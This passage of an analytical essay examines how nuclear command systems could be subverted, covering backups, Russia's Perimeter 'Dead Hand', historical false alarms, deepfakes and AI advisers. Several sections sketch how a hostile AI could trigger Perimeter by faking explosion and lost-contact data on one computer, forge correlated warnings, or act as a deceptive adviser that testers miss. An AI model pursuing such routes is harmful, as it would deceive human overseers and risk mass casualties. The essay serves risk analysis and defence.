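Real systems have backups, which make a launch harder to block. If there were three independent ways to complete each step and the intruder had to break all three, the chance of blocking the launch would fall to about 49 percent. American forces have many such backups. If missiles at Warren lose their launch center, any of the other 14 can take them over. According to Wiese, even if someone had compromised every launch officer in the missile field, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio.

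Some backups help an intruder more than others. An extra radio channel makes launch orders harder to block and gives a forger little help, because it carries the same codes to the same crews. A backup launch control center, such as an aircraft, helps an intruder more because it can launch missiles without the crews on the ground. It has its own crew and checks, but they and their equipment must also be protected.

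Blocking the whole American arsenal would still be extremely hard, since the intruder would have to stop submarines, bombers and hundreds of missiles at the same time. Blocking part of it is more plausible, and a loose circuit card did so by accident in 2010. Such an attack would disable some weapons without letting the intruder direct any.

A blocking attack could still make an unauthorized launch more likely later, because leaders who fear losing the ability to retaliate have an incentive to loosen the checks on launching. According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and the United States cut this back only at the end of the Cold War. If repeated intrusions persuaded a future president to restore that authority, more people could give an order that the crews would accept.

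## Could an automatic retaliation system such as Perimeter be captured?

American commanders with advance authority could have retaliated even if an attack had killed the president. The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its own leaders by building Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which Russia still operates. The system can send launch orders to missiles after the usual commanders are gone. A hostile AI that made Russia's leaders appear dead might trigger a launch without giving an order. Most of the evidence suggests that a small crew would still have to decide whether to launch, but outsiders don't know how free that crew is to refuse.

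### A crew or a machine?

Soviet engineers considered fully automatic systems as well as the one they built, and accounts of Perimeter often confuse them. In an automatic design, sensors would detect nuclear explosions, a computer would establish that the leadership was gone, and the missiles would launch. For *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter. He said that the high command rejected several such automatic designs before 1985. In the system it accepted, he said, the people in the bunker "can" launch, and he stressed the word "can".

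*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a smaller role for those people. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and run the system and concluded that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that machines did the rest.

Senior Soviet officials who spoke to an American defense contractor in the early 1990s contradicted one another about whether Perimeter was fully automatic. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the system would launch everything automatically once sensors picked up light, radioactivity and pressure. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on arms policy, said it worked but was not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said the military had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice.

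The documents suggest that Perimeter depends on a human crew. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a crisis after warning the enemy. The idea lacked support at the top, and the system never ran in that mode. In 1985 one official complained that a fully automatic system had received too little attention. Perimeter had gone on duty that January, so he would have had little reason to complain if it was already automatic. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have to assess the situation, but says the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown. The journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground.

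The Soviet Union tested the last part of the system in November 1984. A rocket carrying a radio transmitter flew within range of an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile then launched and flew to Kamchatka. The test showed that a radio signal from one missile could launch another, but not who or what would decide to launch the first one in a war.

### The conditions for a launch

Perimeter reportedly launches nuclear missiles only after leaders activate it, sensors detect nuclear explosions, its bunker loses contact with the high command, the crew there decides to launch, and command missiles carry the order to the rest of the force.

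Podvig writes that in peacetime the launch equipment physically can't carry out a launch order until the leadership sends a "preliminary command", probably after a conference call between the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. In Blair's account, the General Staff sends a message containing part of the unlock codes, so an intruder would have to obtain them to forge it. Deceiving the leaders looks easier, because a convincing false warning of attack would give them a reason to send the command themselves. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it is not very high, because it does not yet order a launch. Perimeter's builders meant activation to be the cautious choice. Yarynich told Thompson that leaders who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch the system on and wait, instead of deciding within minutes whether to launch.

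Once active, Perimeter monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. An outsider would struggle to fool all of them physically, since an earthquake releases no radiation and a reactor leak does not shake the ground. An intruder inside the computer that collects the readings could falsify the data instead, and published accounts do not mention anyone checking the readings before they reach the bunker. A real explosion would also count as a sign of attack, whoever caused it. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have assumed that a single detonation was an accident and chosen not to respond, but the number of explosions Perimeter requires is not publicly known.

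Lost contact is probably the easiest condition to fake, because an intruder only has to break something. Cutting communications in the ordinary chain of command helps to prevent a launch, but when Perimeter is active it brings a launch closer. The Soviet Union built many channels and several reserve command posts, so the intruder would have to silence every link that the system monitors, or make working links appear dead. According to Thompson, Perimeter would shut down if a link survived and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack. The intruder would have to cut the last link before then.

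Authority then passes to whoever is on duty, who Thompson says is "maybe a 25-year-old junior officer". Thompson suggested to Yarynich that any soldier in that bunker would launch, with the sensors going off and a checklist in front of him. Yarynich answered that he could not say whether he would push the button himself. A crew that doubted its screens might try other radios or listen for civilian broadcasts, but nobody has published what equipment the bunker has. It reportedly lies under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals more than 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, so the officers might feel nothing even if the attack was real.

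Once the crew launches a command missile, it transmits fire orders directly to silos and mobile launchers without anyone else having to agree. Blair writes that local crews "may be completely bypassed". An outsider imitating that signal would need the unlock codes. But by Blair's account, once the General Staff has activated Perimeter, the system's equipment can assemble a complete order that includes the codes, so an intruder already inside that equipment might not have to steal them.

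### What one compromised computer could do

To set off Perimeter, an AI would have to get the system activated, produce signs of explosions, cut off contact and obtain the crew's consent. If, for illustration, it had a one in five chance of achieving each, and the chances were independent, it would succeed on average once in 625 attempts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016).

They may well not be independent. If one computer handles both the sensor readings and the status of the communication links, an intruder in that computer could fake both the explosions and the lost contact on the crew's screens. If the crew always believed its screens, the AI would need only for Perimeter to be activated and to control that one computer, and its chance would rise 25-fold, to 4 percent. A crew with no other source of information would then give no more protection than a fully automatic system. If a real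 crisis had already led Russia's leaders to activate Perimeter, the AI's chance would be 20 percent.

Soviet designers took the risk of unauthorized launches seriously. Podvig reports that they aimed to make one about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, and that they studied how many people should take part in a decision. But any estimate of that likelihood covers only the failures the designers thought of, and they probably did not consider an intruder who could falsify data from several systems at once.

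An AI that deceived Perimeter would trigger a launch of Russia's nuclear missiles without gaining much control over them. The missiles would probably go in one huge salvo to targets that Russian planners had chosen, which would be enough for an AI that wanted a nuclear war. An intruder could also disable Perimeter by making the General Staff appear to be in contact when it was not. That would be more useful to a state planning a surprise attack.

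### The 2026 reports of an upgrade

In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter was on combat duty. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes him describing it as a way to get an order to launchers that other channels could not reach, not as a machine that decides whether to launch. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand, as Perimeter is also known, and President Trump said he had responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to move.

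In September 2026 Danwatch, the Dossier Center and The Sunday Times published findings about the Kosvinsky complex. The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta relayed their evidence that large amounts of building material went there between 2018 and 2024. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026) wrote that, according to one of Perimeter's developers, modernization has made it possible to launch without the final human decision once someone has activated the system in the relevant mode. Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Russian government and founded the Dossier Center, so he is not a neutral source.

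Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, agrees that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade of the complex but finds nothing to suggest it changed the basic principles of Russian command. He also rejects headlines about a "reactivation", because Russia never switched the system off. Podvig and the developer could both be right, since engineers can add an automatic mode that leaders never adopt. Deliveries of building material are evidence that the bunker was strengthened, but they don't show what its software does.

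Perimeter probably still has a crew, but this is less certain than it seemed before September. Public statements from Moscow don't help much. Mikhail Khodarenok, a Russian colonel and military commentator, told the state outlet Vesti that Perimeter "will set off" the nuclear forces if the leadership is out of contact after nuclear strikes. His description fits a system with or without a crew, and Russia benefits if its enemies think retaliation is certain.

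### American rockets and a North Korean law

The United States built command missiles too. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, which the Air Force retired in 1991, used rockets with radio transmitters to broadcast launch orders if other channels failed. Someone would still have had to decide to use it, according to TWZ's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. The rockets broadcast to bomber and missile crews, so an intruder who launched one would also have needed a valid message and the crews' cooperation.

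Thompson reports that the United States also had sensors for nuclear explosions but, fearing accidents, never combined them with the rockets into an automatic system. It relied more on officers in aircraft, which it kept in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990, and it told the Soviets about these flights.

A North Korean law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. The law refers to a plan decided in advance but does not describe sensors or a computer, so "automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders. Its conditions are looser than Perimeter's, because the attack does not have to be nuclear and Kim Jong Un does not have to be dead. A hostile AI would therefore have to fake less than it would to trigger Perimeter. But if people carry out the plan, the AI would still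 have to reach and convince them, and North Korea has few connections to the outside world.

### The case for automatic retaliation

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. They feared faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to recognize an attack, decide and send an order. Their system would use AI to detect the attack and carry out responses chosen in advance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said soon afterward that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. Strategic Command has since promised to keep a human in the loop, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

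Lowther and McGiffin reasonably worry that a president would have too little time to respond, but a system that acts before the president can decide would also act before anyone could notice that a warning was false. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, addresses the same problem by letting leaders wait, since they know that retaliation will follow even if they die. A crew can still make the final decision. Submarines that survive an attack give a country much of the same assurance, provided that someone with the codes is alive to send the order.

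Automation might also make threats more effective. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, and others read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat than the human-controlled one. Members of Parliament were 9 points more likely to favor backing down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not find it more believable.

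The result for Parliament is weak evidence. If about 50 members read each version, chance alone would produce a gap of at least nine points in a simple comparison roughly a third of the time. The public sample is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the public would not make the decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend building such a system. They warn that hackers could use one to start a war between their enemies, and that operators might not understand how an AI trained on data reached its decisions. They also cite the flight-control software that contributed to two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. A false reading from a single sensor could make that software push the aircraft's nose down. Schwartz and Horowitz would like a treaty against automated launch, though they concede it might be impossible to verify. A government could bluff about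 having such a system, since no rival could inspect the code.

The system in their scenario would be much easier to set off than Perimeter. It would launch if sensor data showed that NATO had intervened, and would not require a nuclear explosion, a loss of contact or a crew's consent. Once it was active, an AI that could falsify that data could trigger a launch without persuading anyone.

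## Could false warnings or forged intelligence provoke a nuclear strike?

A hostile AI would not need launch codes to provoke a nuclear strike if it could convince a president that a nuclear attack was already on its way. The president's order would be genuine, so checks against unauthorized launches would not stop the crews from carrying it out. Deceiving the president would not give the AI control of the force, however, so it could not choose the targets or be sure that the president would order a strike.

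False warnings have reached American and Russian command posts several times, and each time people rejected them. But as far as anyone knows, all of them were accidents.

### From a missile launch to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explained the American warning procedure to the Senate after a series of false alarms. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then track the missile. The radars pick up missiles from submarines near the coast within minutes, and missiles from Soviet territory several minutes after that. The Pentagon has since replaced much of the equipment but still uses both kinds of sensor.

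In 1980 most of the data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado. NORAD analyzed it and sent the results to the Pentagon's war room, a backup war room, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If something looked threatening, duty officers at these posts held a missile display conference by telephone. They could escalate to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers and started protective steps such as launching airborne command posts. Only the last stage, a missile attack conference, included the president.

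Officers held 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, another 147 about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences, but nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

Two of the four warnings concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a submarine's missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning, and that he later wrote that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired missiles near the Kuril Islands. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported the next day that the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada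 and the tip of Oregon.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts satellite warning time at 25 to 30 minutes, and the warning time from an early radar system that watched for submarine missiles at three to seven minutes. Officers use part of that time to assess the data and reach the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. This deadline applies only to launch on warning, because a president willing to retaliate after the missiles land has longer.

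The US early-warning system uses both radar and infrared satellites because different things cause false alarms in each. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and its computer reported a missile attack. An infrared satellite detects the heat of rocket exhaust, so the moon would not have triggered the same alarm. A large fire can look like a launch to a satellite, but radar would show no missile approaching. This protection depends on the two sets of readings staying separate until they reach the people who compare them.

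### Test data in 1979 and a failed chip in 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow moved onto the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Many accounts still blame a technician for loading the wrong training tape, which the Archive calls a distortion.

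Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in a top-secret memo, now declassified with Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data straight from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed that it didn't match the warning. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes.

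By then ten fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces did. Brown had reason to play the incident down, but he was writing in secret to a president who could check what he said, so his account is probably more accurate.

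The picture on the screen gave the officers little reason for doubt. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the picture had the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missiles. This is to be expected, since it came from software written to imitate such an attack.

The 1980 alarms looked much less convincing. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another declassified memo from Brown, describes three incidents. On 28 May, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted.

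The second incident began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, when SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, then 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's screen later showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then 220 that had apparently landed. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the posts' screens showed different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific, and it took 33 minutes to end the alert.

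Brzezinski may have come within a minute of calling Carter that night. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. He called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the hour fits and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced.

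The chip failed again on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. SAC's officers had seen the same fault three days earlier, but they sent the crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, finds no reasonable explanation for why the officers let both incidents last so long. He concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees very little, because officers with direct evidence that there was no attack still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's first reaction as prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and starting an engine is easy to reverse. Their argument is good for 3 June but weaker for 6 June, because by then the officers had already seen the fault.

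NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded, the Pentagon also kept a secure telephone link open between the command posts while it reviewed the system, so that people could overrule a false display by voice.

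### Petrov's five missiles and a Norwegian research rocket

Stanislav Petrov's alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that tensions were high because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts that the satellites reported one American missile and then four more. They had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up the missiles minutes later, showed nothing.

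Analysts disagree about how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his job was only to report what he saw. Blair believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard of an attack with a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig disagrees, because the Soviet Union had organized its forces to absorb an attack and strike back afterward. If he is right, a mistaken report from Petrov would probably have led to a very frightening half hour but no launch.

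The fourth alarm reached a head of state. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the coast of Norway to study the northern lights. Its height and range looked to Russian radar crews like those of a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached those crews, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path from beginning to end.

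One former CIA official called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions that, since several sources say officials in Moscow quickly recognized the mistake. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, who had stepped down as head of the CIA about two weeks before the launch, told Congress that Russia had gone on "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". The rocket also flew away from Russia, and Moscow was on good terms with Washington. A second kind of sensor would not have helped much, because the rocket was real and the Russians had to work out what it was for.

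### What a second alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, helps show why separate sensors matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000. This is the prior, the probability before any alarm. Suppose also that a warning system always detects a real attack but gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000.

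In 100,000 ordinary nights there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so a single alarm would have only a 1 percent chance of being real. If two systems each had this false alarm rate and failed independently, both would give a false alarm on the same night only once in a million nights, and a double alarm would be real about 91 percent of the time. But if every false alarm started in a computer that fed both systems, the second alarm would always repeat the first, and the chance of a real attack would still be 1 percent.

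In a crisis, the prior might rise to 1 in 1,000:

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, ordinary night | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| One alarm | 1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms from one corrupted source | 1% | 50% |

In a crisis, a president who believed the two alarms were independent when they shared a source would be almost certain of an attack, although the real chance was only 50 percent. On an ordinary night the error would be larger, with the president estimating a 91 percent chance when the real chance was 1 percent. In 1979 and 1980 the officers avoided this mistake because they could see the sensor data without NORAD's processing. An intruder who could falsify both the sensor data and NORAD's output would remove that check.

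The example makes the president's position look better than it might be, because it treats false alarms as random. Someone forging them could wait for a crisis. If an intruder forged both alarms on one crisis night in ten, two alarms on such a night would signal a real attack only about 1 percent of the time, and a president who knew about the intruder should ignore them. But the president would then ignore a real attack too. Brown was already worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would lead people to dismiss a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack if false data had come first. So a forger could either provoke a strike or help an enemy disable a country's ability to retaliate, depending on whether the victims had learned to believe alarms or dismiss them.

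### Forged orders, voices and images

Forged intelligence is unlikely to cause a launch by itself. A missile crew needs valid codes, so a fake video of the president would not persuade it to launch. But forgeries could convince leaders that an enemy was preparing to attack, which would move their situation from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. They might then believe a false alarm that they would have dismissed a week earlier.

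The best-known forged order of the war in Ukraine failed. On 16 March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian television channel's website to post a video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The face and voice were poor imitations, and the Ukrainian government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a fake. Zelensky quickly posted a video of himself denying it. No units are known to have surrendered because of the fake.

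False material spread much more widely when India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Some Indian news outlets reported as true an altered video that appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. People on both sides passed off video-game footage as combat. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his country's air force in parliament by quoting a fake front page of a British newspaper. The forgery deceived a senior official of a nuclear-armed state during a war, but it praised his own side. There is no public evidence that either government ordered or called off an attack because of forged material.

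Cruder deceptions have had more effect. In November 2008, after gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. The Pakistani press reported that the air force went on high alert as a result. In December 2016, Pakistan's defense minister read a fabricated news story in which Israel threatened his country with a nuclear attack, and replied publicly that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Neither hoax required AI. The 2008 call worked for a while because it came during a crisis, when Pakistan's leaders expected a threat from India.

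AI makes such a call easier to stage. In 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio's voice to contact at least three foreign ministers, though officials said the attempts failed. AI can also forge satellite images, and in 2021 researchers at the University of Washington used it to produce false ones of an American city. A government with its own satellites can check a suspect image by taking another. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer satellites and may depend more on images from companies or allies. Journalists and the public depend on such images almost entirely.

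### AI systems that advise commanders

If commanders rely on an AI system to interpret warnings and intelligence, an attacker who corrupts it may not have to forge the evidence. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) was an early warning of this danger. It followed three workshops in 2017, at which RAND brought together nuclear specialists and AI researchers to discuss what might happen by 2040. Geist and Lohn thought it unlikely that anyone would connect AI directly to the launchers. They were more concerned that commanders would come to trust an AI adviser because it had performed so well at other tasks.

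They described three ways to subvert such an adviser. An attacker could hack it, for example to change its conclusions before they reach the display. The faulty chip did almost the same thing by accident in 1980, when it corrupted NORAD's messages after the analysis had finished. An attacker could also tamper with the system's training data, or behave misleadingly for years so that the system learns a false pattern. Finally, an attacker with no access to the system could present it, once finished, with inputs that lead it to the wrong answer. Researchers had already done this to image-recognition software with changes too small for people to see.

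The people at the workshops disagreed about how much this mattered. The "Complacents", as Geist and Lohn called them, thought nuclear decisions were too complicated for AI to contribute much. The "Alarmists" wanted to keep AI out of nuclear decisions altogether. The "Subversionists" expected that an enemy would always be able to trick the AI. A country might feel safer if it could hide its missiles from an enemy's AI, but it might also be tempted to strike first if it thought the AI would miss the attack.

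Geist and Lohn also thought that better AI could reduce false alarms and that a well-tested AI adviser might make fewer mistakes than people do. Workshop participants agreed that the most dangerous time would come just after a new capability arrived, before anyone understood its faults.

Their timetable now looks cautious. They used the computer game StarCraft as an example of a military-style problem that AI had not yet mastered, but an AI system reached the game's top league in 2019. Their objection about data has held up better, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war that a system could learn from. They also dismissed the idea of a malevolent AI as a "Hollywood nightmare" and assumed that any subversion would come from a foreign state. If the AI adviser itself were hostile, nobody would need to hack it, and testers looking for signs of outside interference would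 find none. RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk did consider an AI that deceives the people in charge.

Podvig asks readers to imagine that in June 1980 SAC's officers had been looking at an assessment from a sophisticated AI instead of a row of numbers. They could still have telephoned NORAD, but the call might not have settled anything if NORAD didn't know how the AI had reached its assessment either. He thinks that whether a warning network uses AI matters less than its layout and whether its designers assume that an attack could come at any minute. This seems right about the past. An AI adviser would make layout matter even more, because it could merge the satellite and radar data into one answer before anyone had compared them.

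### How far the record of skepticism can be trusted

People stopped all four of the famous false alarms, usually by asking whether another sensor had detected anything or whether the attack made military sense. Brown took the 1979 incident as evidence that human judgment could override computer mistakes.

Four cases are a small sample, though. If each alarm had carried a 20 percent chance of a nuclear launch, all four would still have passed safely about 41 percent of the time. Duty officers and generals also rejected the American alarms before any president had to decide, and Yeltsin in 1995 is the only leader in the four cases known to have had the nuclear briefcase open. Almost nothing is known about how a president would react to an unresolved warning with five minutes left.

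According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticisms, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the 1979 and 1980 false alarms could have been much more dangerous during a serious dispute with Moscow, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. He also thinks officials learned too little from the alarms because they blamed cheap chips and individual errors instead of the system's design.

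An intelligent deceiver would try to avoid the clues that exposed earlier false alarms as accidents, such as an attack of only five missiles or different attacks appearing at different command posts. It would still have to falsify several separate sources at once and keep them consistent while people checked with one another by telephone. This would be hard to do when the system's operators are looking for mistakes. But the deceiver might not have to forge everything. If a false warning in one country sends bombers to their runways, the other country's satellites may detect real preparations for war. When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a Pentagon official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

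Leaders can best protect themselves against false warnings by allowing more time to decide. A president who is prepared to wait for the first nuclear explosion does not have to judge whether a warning is real, and submarines at sea could still retaliate afterward. But if the attack is real, waiting might mean losing the land-based missiles, the bombers on the ground and the president. American presidents have therefore kept the option of launching on warning, and a convincing forgery could lead one of them to use it.

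## Who controls nuclear weapons when political authority is contested?

The checks on a nuclear launch depend on officers knowing whose orders count. In a coup, a mutiny or the breakup of a country, they may not know, and different people can have custody of the weapons, use control and legitimacy. Custody means physically holding a weapon. Use control means being able to detonate it, which may take a code, special equipment or trained technicians. Legitimacy means that the people in the chain of command recognize someone as entitled to order its use.

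Around 2000, President Clinton reportedly lost his "biscuit", the card with his identification code, and nobody found out for several months (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013, *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*). He was still entitled to order a launch, but he couldn't have proved his identity in the usual way. Anyone who stole the card would have had the code but no right to use it. Codes help prevent unauthorized use of the weapons, but they can't secure legitimacy, because it depends on what officers believe.

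In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes two ways for civilians to control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, they keep the means of using the weapons away from the soldiers who handle them, while under delegative control they trust the soldiers with those means. Assertive control is safer if the army is disloyal, but whoever takes over the civilians' offices may also take over their codes, whereas under delegative control the officers have to decide whose orders to follow.

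### A French nuclear test during a revolt

In April 1961, four generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. France was then preparing its fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. The usual account is that the French government rushed the test to keep the bomb from the rebels. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins once dismissed this as a rumor, but a later book of his, described in RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013), considers whether the generals might have acquired a nuclear device. Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructed the events from witnesses' accounts for his collection with Sokolski, takes a position somewhere between these two views.

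General Jean Thiry, who ran the tests and reported to Paris, had custody of the device. But the base answered for local security to the army's Sahara command, whose general joined the rebels and told every unit to obey their leader, Maurice Challe. Thiry therefore received contradictory orders. Paris told him to bring the test forward. Challe, a fellow air force general who knew him well, telephoned and asked him to save the bomb for the rebels, to which Thiry reportedly answered, "Yes, yes, we'll see."

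He hesitated for about a day. Some witnesses thought he had sided with the rebels, while the engineer Pierre Billaud suspected that he was using a bad weather forecast as an excuse to wait and see who would win. Some troops at Reggan openly sympathized with the revolt. To move the device to its tower, about 50 kilometers away, the team sent the guarded convoy out empty, and an engineer drove the vital parts in his own Citroën. Thiry's team set off the bomb at 6:05 on the morning of 25 April. It yielded roughly 1 kiloton instead of the planned 6 to 18. Nobody at Reggan knew that the rebel generals had given up about four hours earlier.

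The rebels could hardly have used the device as a weapon, because machinery in the test tower had to complete its assembly and they would have needed to design another way to detonate it. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), a comment on an early draft of Tertrais's chapter, describes the plotters as uninterested in the device or unaware of its value. Challe's telephone call suggests he saw some value in it, but he never sent troops to take it. Tertrais concludes that the device was never in real danger and that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge. The rebels could still have used the device for blackmail, as people at the base feared.

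### China's Cultural Revolution

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in China in 1966 against supposed enemies within the Communist Party, and by September the engineers at the country's main nuclear weapons factory had split into rival factions. Mark Stokes, an American specialist on the Chinese military, describes three incidents that followed. In October the new missile force fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated parts of western China, a test that some people considered unauthorized. In January 1967 a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie Rongzhen, who headed the weapons program, had the group intercepted. A month later the military commander in Xinjiang threatened to seize the nuclear test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the movement's young militants.

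The government regained control by force. Troops killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper office in the factory's province. Premier Zhou Enlai then declared martial law there in March and put the army in charge of the factory. China tested its first hydrogen bomb three months later.

A separate organization, 22 Base, held the warheads, so a rebellious missile unit would normally have had none to put on its missiles. Little is known about any codes from that time. The Xinjiang commander used his threat to put pressure on Mao, and there is no sign that he planned to detonate anything.

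In October 1969 China's defense minister, Lin Biao, put the army on higher alert, apparently without asking Mao. Feaver takes Stokes to mean that Mao saw this as an attempt to take control of the nuclear weapons. Stokes is more tentative, and the public evidence is too limited to show whether Mao did. Stokes thinks the turmoil encouraged China to keep most of its warheads in one heavily guarded mountain complex under the party's top military body. That makes theft by a local faction harder, but it helps much less if the factions are fighting for control of the party.

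### The August 1991 coup in Moscow

On 18 August 1991 senior Soviet officials isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea to stop him from signing a treaty that would have loosened the union. The officials included the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, which guarded Gorbachev and controlled his communications. At 4:32 p.m. the KGB cut his communications, including the link to the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear launch. The next day the officer in charge of the briefcases flew to Crimea and took Gorbachev's back to Moscow. Gorbachev was without it for about 73 hours.

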